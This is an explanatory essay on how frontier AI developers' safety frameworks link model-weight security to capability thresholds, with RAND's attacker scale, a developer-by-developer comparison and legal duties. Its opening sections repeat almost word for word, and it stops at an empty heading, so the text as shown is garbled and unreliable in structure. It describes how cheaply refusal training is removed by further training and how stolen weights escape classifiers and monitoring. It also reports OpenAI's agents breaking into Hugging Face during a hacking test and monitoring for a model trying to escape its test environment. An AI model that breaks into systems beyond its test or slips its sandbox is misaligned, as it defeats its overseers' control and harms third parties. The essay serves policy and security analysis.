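# Capability thresholds that trigger model-weight security in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

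## Why safety claims about a model depend on who holds its weights

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for handling catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger protection. Some of that protection limits what customers can get out of the model, and the rest is meant to stop people from stealing it. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which took effect in May 2025, requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal a model's weights.

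A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is good. To answer a question, a language model converts the text into numbers and passes them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are the multipliers. Nearly everything the model can do is in the weights. They are stored as ordinary data files, which took up terabytes for leading models in 2024, and a copy works as well as the original.

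Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, $1,000 buys about 150 million words of output. Thieves without a large operator's economies of scale would pay more, but still a tiny fraction of the training cost. They would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in the model's calculations. RAND did not see that as much of an obstacle, because the architecture is much less information than the weights, more employees have to know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

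### Safeguards inside the weights and outside them

Some of a developer's safeguards are part of the weights. The main one is safety training, in which the developer trains a finished model further to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic included refusal training in the baseline protections it applied to all its models before May 2025. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

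Other safeguards consist of separate software and people between the model and its users. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the ones added for Claude Opus 4. Classifiers, themselves language models, check what the user types and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of harmful information in real time. At first this class covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards and catch some of what the classifiers missed. Anthropic pays outside researchers who report ways around the classifiers, and it aims to close each new gap within days or weeks. It can also act against the users themselves. Its September 2026 threat report describes disrupting several hacking campaigns that used its models and sharing intelligence on them with the authorities (Anthropic, 2026).

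Safeguards outside a model protect only the traffic that its developer sends through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic first deployed its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026.

### What a theft does to the claim

A developer may claim that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, the claim stays true no matter who holds the weights. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the claim relies on safeguards. The model usually refuses, classifiers catch many of the requests that get past the refusals, and staff look for users who keep trying. These safeguards all depend on the developer running the model.

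Thieves who copy a model's weights onto their own computers do not get the classifiers and monitoring, which are separate programs on the developer's servers. The developer cannot close the thieves' accounts or read logs of how they use the model. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the thieves can remove it by training the weights further. The developer's safety claim is still accurate for customers of the official service but false for the stolen copy. The claim therefore holds for the model as a whole only as long as the developer controls every copy.

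Anthropic reasons similarly. The biosecurity specialists it consulted thought that most of the danger from AI help lies in long projects with many exchanges, so the company doesn't try very hard to block single facts that anyone can look up. It concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a jailbreak and gets what Anthropic calls "persistent and unfettered access". One condition for releasing a dangerous model is a test in which people with realistic resources try, and consistently fail, to get seriously harmful help from it. In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic concedes that this test may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if someone releases the weights, since further training probably makes the safeguards easy to bypass or remove. By Anthropic's own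 account, then, its promise to prevent misuse depends on keeping the weights from being stolen.

Once others hold a model's weights, its developer also loses the power to correct mistakes in those copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because it published the weights for anyone to download. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and nobody can recall the copies. The same would be true of a stolen model.

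### How easily refusals come off

The argument assumes that safety training is easy to remove. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has the same access to its weights that a thief would have to a stolen model's. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested the assumption on a nearly final version of gpt-oss before its release. The model had gone through extensive safety training, but after a little further training, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to near 0%. It kept its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

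The team had OpenAI's in-house tools and expertise, so its result shows that removal can work without damaging the model, but is weaker evidence of how cheaply it can be done. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes safeguards on open-weight models as "quickly and cheaply removed", and Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. In 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, which found almost no guardrails left on models of this kind. I would treat the premise as settled for current refusal training.

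## Why safety claims about a model depend on who holds its weights

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for handling the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as the ability to give real help with making a biological weapon, at which a model requires stronger protection. Some of these protections limit what customers can get out of the model, and the rest are meant to stop people from stealing it. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which took effect in May 2025, requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers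 who try to steal a model's weights.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. To answer a question, a language model converts the text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the multipliers, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Nearly everything the model can do is in the weights. They are stored in files, which took up terabytes for leading models in 2024, and a copy works as well as the original.

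Training a model costs far more than using its weights afterwards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, $1,000 buys about 150 million words of output. Thieves without a large operator's economies of scale would pay more, but still a tiny fraction of the training cost. They would also need the model's architecture, the structure of the calculations that use the weights. RAND did not see that as much of an obstacle, because the architecture contains far less information than the weights, more employees have to know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

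### Safeguards inside the weights and outside them

Some of a developer's safeguards are part of the weights. The main one is safety training, in which the developer further trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic included refusal training in the baseline protections it applied to all its models before May 2025. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

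Other safeguards are separate software, and people, that stand between the model and its users. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ones Anthropic added for Claude Opus 4. Classifiers, which are also language models, read what the user types and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of harmful information in real time. At first this class covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards and catch some of what the classifiers missed. Anthropic pays outside researchers who report ways around the classifiers, and it aims to close each new gap within days or weeks. It can also act against the users themselves. Its September 2026 threat report (Anthropic, 2026) describes how it disrupted several hacking campaigns and shared intelligence on them with the authorities.

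Safeguards outside a model's weights protect only the traffic that a developer sends through them. Anthropic first deployed its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

### What a theft does to the claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the model lacks the ability, the claim is true no matter who holds the weights. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the claim instead relies on the model usually refusing, classifiers catching many of the requests that get past the refusals, and staff looking for users who keep trying. All of this depends on the developer being the one running the model.

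Thieves who copy a model's weights onto their own computers can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, which are separate programs on the developer's servers. The developer can't see how they use the copy or cut off their access. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the thieves can remove it by training the weights further. The developer's safety claim is still accurate for customers of the official service but false for the stolen copy, so it holds for the model as a whole only while the developer controls every copy.

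Anthropic reasons similarly. The biosecurity specialists it consulted thought that most of the danger from AI help lies in long projects with many exchanges, so the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks rather than on blocking single facts that anyone can look up. Universal jailbreaks are prompting methods that reliably bypass a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a jailbreak and gets what Anthropic calls "persistent and unfettered access". One condition in the RSP for releasing a dangerous model is that testers with realistic resources consistently fail to get seriously harmful help from it. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this test may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if someone releases the weights, since further training probably makes the safeguards easy to remove. By the company's own account, its claim to prevent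 misuse therefore depends on preventing theft of the weights.

A developer also loses the power to correct its mistakes once others hold a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its published weights. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and nobody can recall those copies, just as nobody could easily recall stolen weights.

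### How easily refusals come off

The argument assumes that removing safety training takes few resources. The evidence comes from open-weight models, because a person who downloads one has the same access to its weights as a thief would. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on a model from OpenAI, their employer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they took a nearly final version that had gone through extensive safety training and trained it a little further. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to near 0%, and it kept its abilities on benchmarks such as a set of difficult science questions.

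The team had OpenAI's in-house tools and expertise, so its result shows that safeguards can be removed without damaging the model, but is weaker evidence of how easily others could do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes safeguards on open-weight models as "quickly and cheaply removed", and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. In 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a pilot test of terrorist misuse that found almost no guardrails left on such models. The premise looks settled for refusal training as developers practice it today.

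Filtering the training data holds up better, since a thief cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering can resist hostile retraining more than ten times as well as defenses added after training. But when OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for narrow topics. It is an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

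The only kind of safety claim that still holds after a theft is therefore that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, even after a determined attempt to make it do so. OpenAI tried to establish this for gpt-oss. Wallace's team trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. The trained model still fell short overall of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its own "High" threshold, and this contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Once a model is past the threshold, the developer can no longer make this claim and has to rely on safeguards that require control of the weights, which is why weight security is tied to capability thresholds.

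### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Controlling every copy of a model's weights is hard. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A single copy on a poorly protected machine is enough for a leak, and Thiergart noted in the talk *Security* (2025) that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. No developer can rule out theft by every attacker, so a useful promise has to specify which attackers it covers, and RAND built its scale for that purpose.

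The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attacking operations by resources and skill into five classes of operational capacity (OC), OC1 to OC5. They then listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Some are everyday methods, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others include bribery, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's equipment, armed break-in and military takeover. Two of the 38, model extraction and distillation, don't involve breaking into the weight files, because the attacker reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers.

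The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker. The scale places each defense at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it counters, and each level includes all the defenses below it. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and within reach of OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably have no defense against them.

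| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they are | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
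| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Tightly restricted access to weights, software interfaces that hinder copying, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
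| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such states put first | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, though usually only most of their attempts, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and thought that no one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice.

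The experts agreed about the lower end of the scale but disagreed sharply about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that announces SL4 is therefore relying on a definition that experts dispute much more than that of SL2.

The scale also leaves out how often attacks happen. RAND's scores estimate whether a single operation would succeed with a given method against an average technology company with ordinary security. They are not forecasts of theft, which becomes more likely with repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Counting known thefts would not reveal how often attacks happen either, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the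 vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Another weakness has appeared since 2024. The classes are based on the assumption that money, staff and skill separate a lone hacker from a state, but Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that AI has collapsed that gap in labor and tools. Its cases include an activist and a few financially motivated individuals who sustained campaigns against many victims, as a state espionage operator did. RAND had warned that its feasibility scores could change substantially over time. If Anthropic is right, some attackers who belonged in OC2 when RAND wrote now have abilities that RAND assigned to higher classes, and an SL2 system stops fewer of the attackers it was meant to stop.

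RAND offers its lists of measures for information and states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a place on the scale is not a certification. Outsiders have published their own ratings of which levels developers have reached. The 2024 scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. A developer's research know-how can leak in a conversation, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of levels for it.

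RAND also left open which level any particular model needs. Its levels match security measures to the attackers they would probably stop. Developers choose which attackers to defend against when their frameworks attach a level of protection to a capability threshold.

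## Which capability levels trigger which weight protections, developer by developer

At least twelve companies have published policies that tie protections to capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. All twelve policies include provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but they differ much more on weight security. OpenAI requires a list of security practices but doesn't say which attackers they should stop. Google DeepMind describes the attackers using RAND's scale, but it only recommends the protection and may accept less.

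### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* appears to be the second, from April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research), and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at High would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a model at Critical could open an unprecedented route to it. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

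OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can reach the threshold even if other AI systems on the market are nearly as helpful. In hacking, High means automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. In self-improvement, it means helping OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

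All three of OpenAI's High thresholds trigger the same security standard. OpenAI must meet it while developing a High model, but it needs safeguards against malicious users only before offering the model to outsiders. This order makes sense because a thief can copy an unreleased model. For self-improvement, security is the only safeguard OpenAI lists at High. By that threshold, OpenAI says it needs to be well on the way to the much larger security investments that Critical would require.

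The High standard resembles good practice at a large technology company. OpenAI limits access to people who need it for their jobs, requires multifactor login from managed devices, and wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. It vets suppliers, has security staff on call around the clock, brings in outside auditors and stages attacks on its own systems. The document refers to general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and does not use RAND's levels. It describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries", so an outsider can't tell whether a High model should withstand a ransomware gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service. The list also omits an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network and so slows the copying of large weight files.

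In April 2025, OpenAI had no security standard for models at its Critical capability level, and it committed to halt further development of any such model until it had specified one. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help. It is Critical in hacking if it can, on its own, find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. It is Critical in self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, lists the missing response to Critical models among the framework's weaknesses.

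The halt applies to development regardless of release plans, but OpenAI sets the standard for lifting it. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises whether safeguards are sufficient. The CEO or a designee then decides, and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements in an area where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information supporting its claim to be more protective. The clause seems to cover weight protection too, because "safeguards" includes security controls elsewhere in the document.

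The rationale for the clause is that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's precautions prevent less. For weight security, this argument works if the rival's weights are free to download, because a thief then gains little by stealing an equivalent model from OpenAI. It is weaker if the rival has merely guarded its weights badly. Thieves may not have stolen them yet, and looser security at OpenAI would give thieves a second easy target.

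### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

The halt rule became relevant in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It introduced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

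OpenAI's research systems were already under scrutiny because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 1, 2026) reports that OpenAI restarted this run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. It also confirms that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in hacking, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra.

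Development therefore slowed overall and partly stopped, but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In its announcements, OpenAI describes measures for Astra and similar models but doesn't give a general list of Critical security controls like the one for High. It also doesn't specify which thieves the new protections should stop.

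OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names two measures aimed directly at theft, encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints (the copies of a model's weights that a developer saves during training). Most of the other measures guard against the model itself. OpenAI isolates workloads so that a model skilled at hacking cannot break out of its test environment, and it monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs of an attempt. The isolation probably makes theft harder too, because OpenAI designed its network controls so that compromising a single workload does not give an attacker unauthorized internet access, the obvious way to steal the weights.

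In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, it committed to "evolve" the document to bring together the new safeguards across training and release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite prompted by Astra. On September 28, with Astra already on sale, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers safeguards from research through to release, including a review before a model passes from one stage to the next. OpenAI's practices have thus moved ahead of its written policy, since the April 2025 text includes the halt at Critical but not what OpenAI now does to keep a Critical model's weights safe.

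### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody took precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy that dates from 2024, sets CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and speeding up or automating AI research. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which lie below the CCLs and cover "significant" rather than "severe" harm.

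Google DeepMind began recommending a security level for each CCL in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). For misuse, meaning weapons, hacking and manipulation, it recommended RAND's SL2, which should stop professional hackers making a moderate effort. Version 3.1 raises this to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the SL2 baseline, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the research organization GovAI. Google now wants background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams dedicated to insider risk, simulated attacks that imitate well-funded adversaries, and a team that searches for intruders and can respond at any hour.

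RAND's SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Google has moved its misuse recommendation toward those attackers without adopting SL3, which also calls for measures such as software interfaces that hinder the copying of weights. Google recommended stronger protection for AI research capabilities than for misuse capabilities such as helping people make weapons. The 2025 versions of its framework paired SL3 with a model that substantially accelerates AI development and SL4 with one that can automate it.

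Google DeepMind recommends these security levels but does not require them. Once a model reaches a misuse CCL, the company regards further development or release as acceptable if the model's security reaches the recommended level, or if the company otherwise judges it adequate. For example, it could judge security adequate because the existing protections match or exceed those on other models with similar abilities, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

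Both Google and OpenAI can therefore consider their rivals' conduct, but Google's rule is less strict. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, announce its own change, and remain more protective than the rival. Google only has to match the security that others give to similar models, and its rule does not require it to disclose that it relied on the comparison. If several developers reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own.

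The rule is stricter in its timing because it applies to further development as well as external release, whereas Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. A model with inadequate security would fail the test for continued development. That would amount to a pause, although the document never uses that word or says who would order one. The GovAI post praises the higher security standard but criticizes the new governance section for leaving open who makes which decisions and who can block a release.

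### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and open-weight developers

Meta published its framework in February 2025, when it was releasing the weights of its leading models for anyone to download. Its thresholds therefore determine whether it releases a model as well as how it protects the weights. Meta defined a High-risk model as one that gives significant help toward a catastrophic scenario without fully enabling it, and a Critical-risk model as one that would uniquely enable the scenario. It would not release a High-risk model, and would restrict it to a core research team, with protection against hacking and theft. If a model reached Critical risk, Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. It promised to protect Critical-risk models against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which weakens the commitment for the models that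 most need it.

Microsoft's framework, from the same month, is closer to Anthropic's because it specifies which attackers its protections should stop. For High-risk models, Microsoft committed to protecting against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It reserved its strongest protection for Critical models and acknowledged that security practice still had to mature before anyone could secure them properly. Amazon, also in February 2025, set Critical thresholds for CBRN weapons, hacking and automated AI research. It said it would prevent unauthorized access to the weights of models that crossed them, but did not specify which attackers its measures should stop.

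xAI took another route in its August 2025 framework. It stated that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This applied to its models generally, without waiting for a capability threshold, so xAI did not have to show that a model was dangerous before the protection was due. On the other hand, it specified no stronger protection for a more dangerous model.

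None of the twelve developers in METR's comparison is Chinese. The closest Chinese counterpart to their frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk and offers other developers a template. Developers that publish their weights have less use for rules on theft, because anyone can download those weights. They need a rule like Meta's against publishing models above some level of danger, and security for the models they withhold.

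### The rules side by side

The table lists the rules for the thresholds most relevant to weight security. Its Anthropic row follows the October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2024), which the company has since revised. A "duty" here means a requirement the developer set for itself.

| Developer | Threshold | Security required | Attackers named | Duty or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
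| Anthropic (October 2024) | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and deploying CBRN weapons; automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | ASL-3 Security Standard: highly protected against most attempts to steal weights; probably more for AI research | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, untargeted state programs. Excludes states that specifically target the company | Duty |
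| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Meaningful help to novices in making known biological or chemical threats; automated hacking; a strong AI research assistant | A list of practices, including layered defenses, restricted access and outside audits | Only "external and internal adversaries" | Duty, adjustable if a rival releases a model without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | New biological threats; autonomous zero-day attacks; fully automated AI research | Halt development until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard | None | Duty, which OpenAI can end by setting the standard |
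| Google DeepMind, misuse (April 2026) | CCLs for CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation | Security Level 2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Recommendation; Google may judge other security adequate |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (2025 versions) | AI that substantially accelerates or automates AI development | SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for automation | Those of the RAND level | Recommendation |
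| Meta (February 2025) | High: significant help toward a catastrophic scenario. Critical: uniquely enables it | Restricted access and protection against theft; development stops at Critical | None | Duty, limited at Critical to what is feasible and commercially practicable |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | High or Critical risk in a tracked area | High: protection against most of the named attackers. Critical: the strongest available | Cybercrime groups, insiders | Duty |
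| Amazon (February 2025) | Critical thresholds for CBRN weapons, hacking and AI research | Measures against unauthorized access to weights | None | Duty |
| xAI (August 2025) | None; applies generally | Enough to prevent theft of critical model information | Motivated non-state attackers | Statement of existing practice |

### One dangerous model under each set of rules

Suppose a developer has finished training a model that can coach a biology graduate through turning a known pathogen into a weapon. The model is unremarkable at hacking and AI research, and the developer has not yet released it.

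Under Anthropic's 2024 text, this model would cross the CBRN threshold, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic would have to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard before training or deploying models above the threshold, and have the matching safeguards against misuse in place before release.

OpenAI would rate the model High. It would have to follow its list of security practices immediately, since these apply during development, and put its safeguards against malicious users in place before external release. It would not have to halt development unless the model could also help an expert design a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, which would make the model Critical.

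Google's weight protections would depend on how bad it expected the resulting attacks to be. Both of its CBRN thresholds cover help to attackers with low to medium resources, and the GovAI post points out that they differ only in whether the harm is "severe" or "significant", a distinction the framework does not explain in practice. If Google chose "severe", it would recommend Security Level 2+, but could still go ahead with less if it judged its security adequate. If it chose "significant", it would apply a lighter process in proportion to the harm.

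Meta would have to decide whether the model uniquely enabled a catastrophe. It would stop development if the graduate could not have caused the catastrophe without the model and Meta could not reduce the risk. If the model only helped significantly, Meta would keep it in-house under restricted access. Microsoft would probably rate the model High-risk, which requires protection against cybercrime groups and insiders. The model nearly matches Amazon's CBRN threshold, which covers models that let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, so Amazon would have to apply its general measures against unauthorized access. xAI's framework would require no additional protection.

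The frameworks agree that such a model is dangerous but differ on how well its developer must protect the weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI commit to being able to stop most well-funded criminal gangs from stealing them, Google recommends being able to, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon promise protection without specifying its strength. None of the rules for this model commits a developer to keeping the weights safe from government hackers who specifically target the company. Anthropic's policy explicitly excludes such attackers, and the others either cover only non-state groups and insiders or don't address them.

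### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Several developers' own frameworks do not name these attackers. The Code does not prescribe a RAND level, so signatories choose their own target. Meta declined to sign the Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act.

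California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. As in Europe, the developer chooses the level of protection. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but weight theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

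California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the California model after amendments she negotiated, and takes effect in January 2027.

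The legal duty applies to whichever document a developer publishes as its framework under the law, which may not be the one with the capability thresholds. For California, OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, which also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. It sorts models into tiers and describes the dangerous ones in much the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*. In biology, Tier 2 matches High and Tier 3 matches Critical. Unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, it does not commit OpenAI to halt development at Tier 3, and its security measures do not depend on the tier.

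Those measures are more specific about weights than the High standard in the older document. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit and logs access to them, and its access controls include approval by several people. It screens staff, limits how fast anyone can query the interfaces to model parameters, and by default restricts the outgoing connections of running models. The law may therefore have given outsiders firmer assurance about ordinary protections, but the promise to stop at Critical remains in the older document, which OpenAI reserves for practices that can go beyond its legal obligations. That promise still carries some legal risk, since SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

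Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework too. The GovAI post calls such a separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent choice to keep a single document. With a single document, Google has to comply with its security recommendations, but the document also lets it judge other security adequate, so it could accept less than Security Level 2+ and still comply.

Developers can also change the frameworks that the law requires them to follow. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and OpenAI's framework includes the same deadline. A company could therefore legally lower its weight security, as long as it changed its framework and explained why.

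## The case for raising security in steps as models grow more dangerous

Most of the frameworks leave ordinary protections in place until a model reaches a threshold, mainly because stronger security takes so much staff time. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic estimated that the ASL-3 Security Standard would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees with security and related work. Strong security also gets in researchers' way. In October 2024, Anthropic was planning to end standing high-privilege access to weights, require a stated reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access, and block unapproved software on work computers. If a model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, its theft does little damage to public safety, so these measures bring little benefit. The developer does better to spend the effort on models that would be dangerous if stolen.

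### If-then commitments

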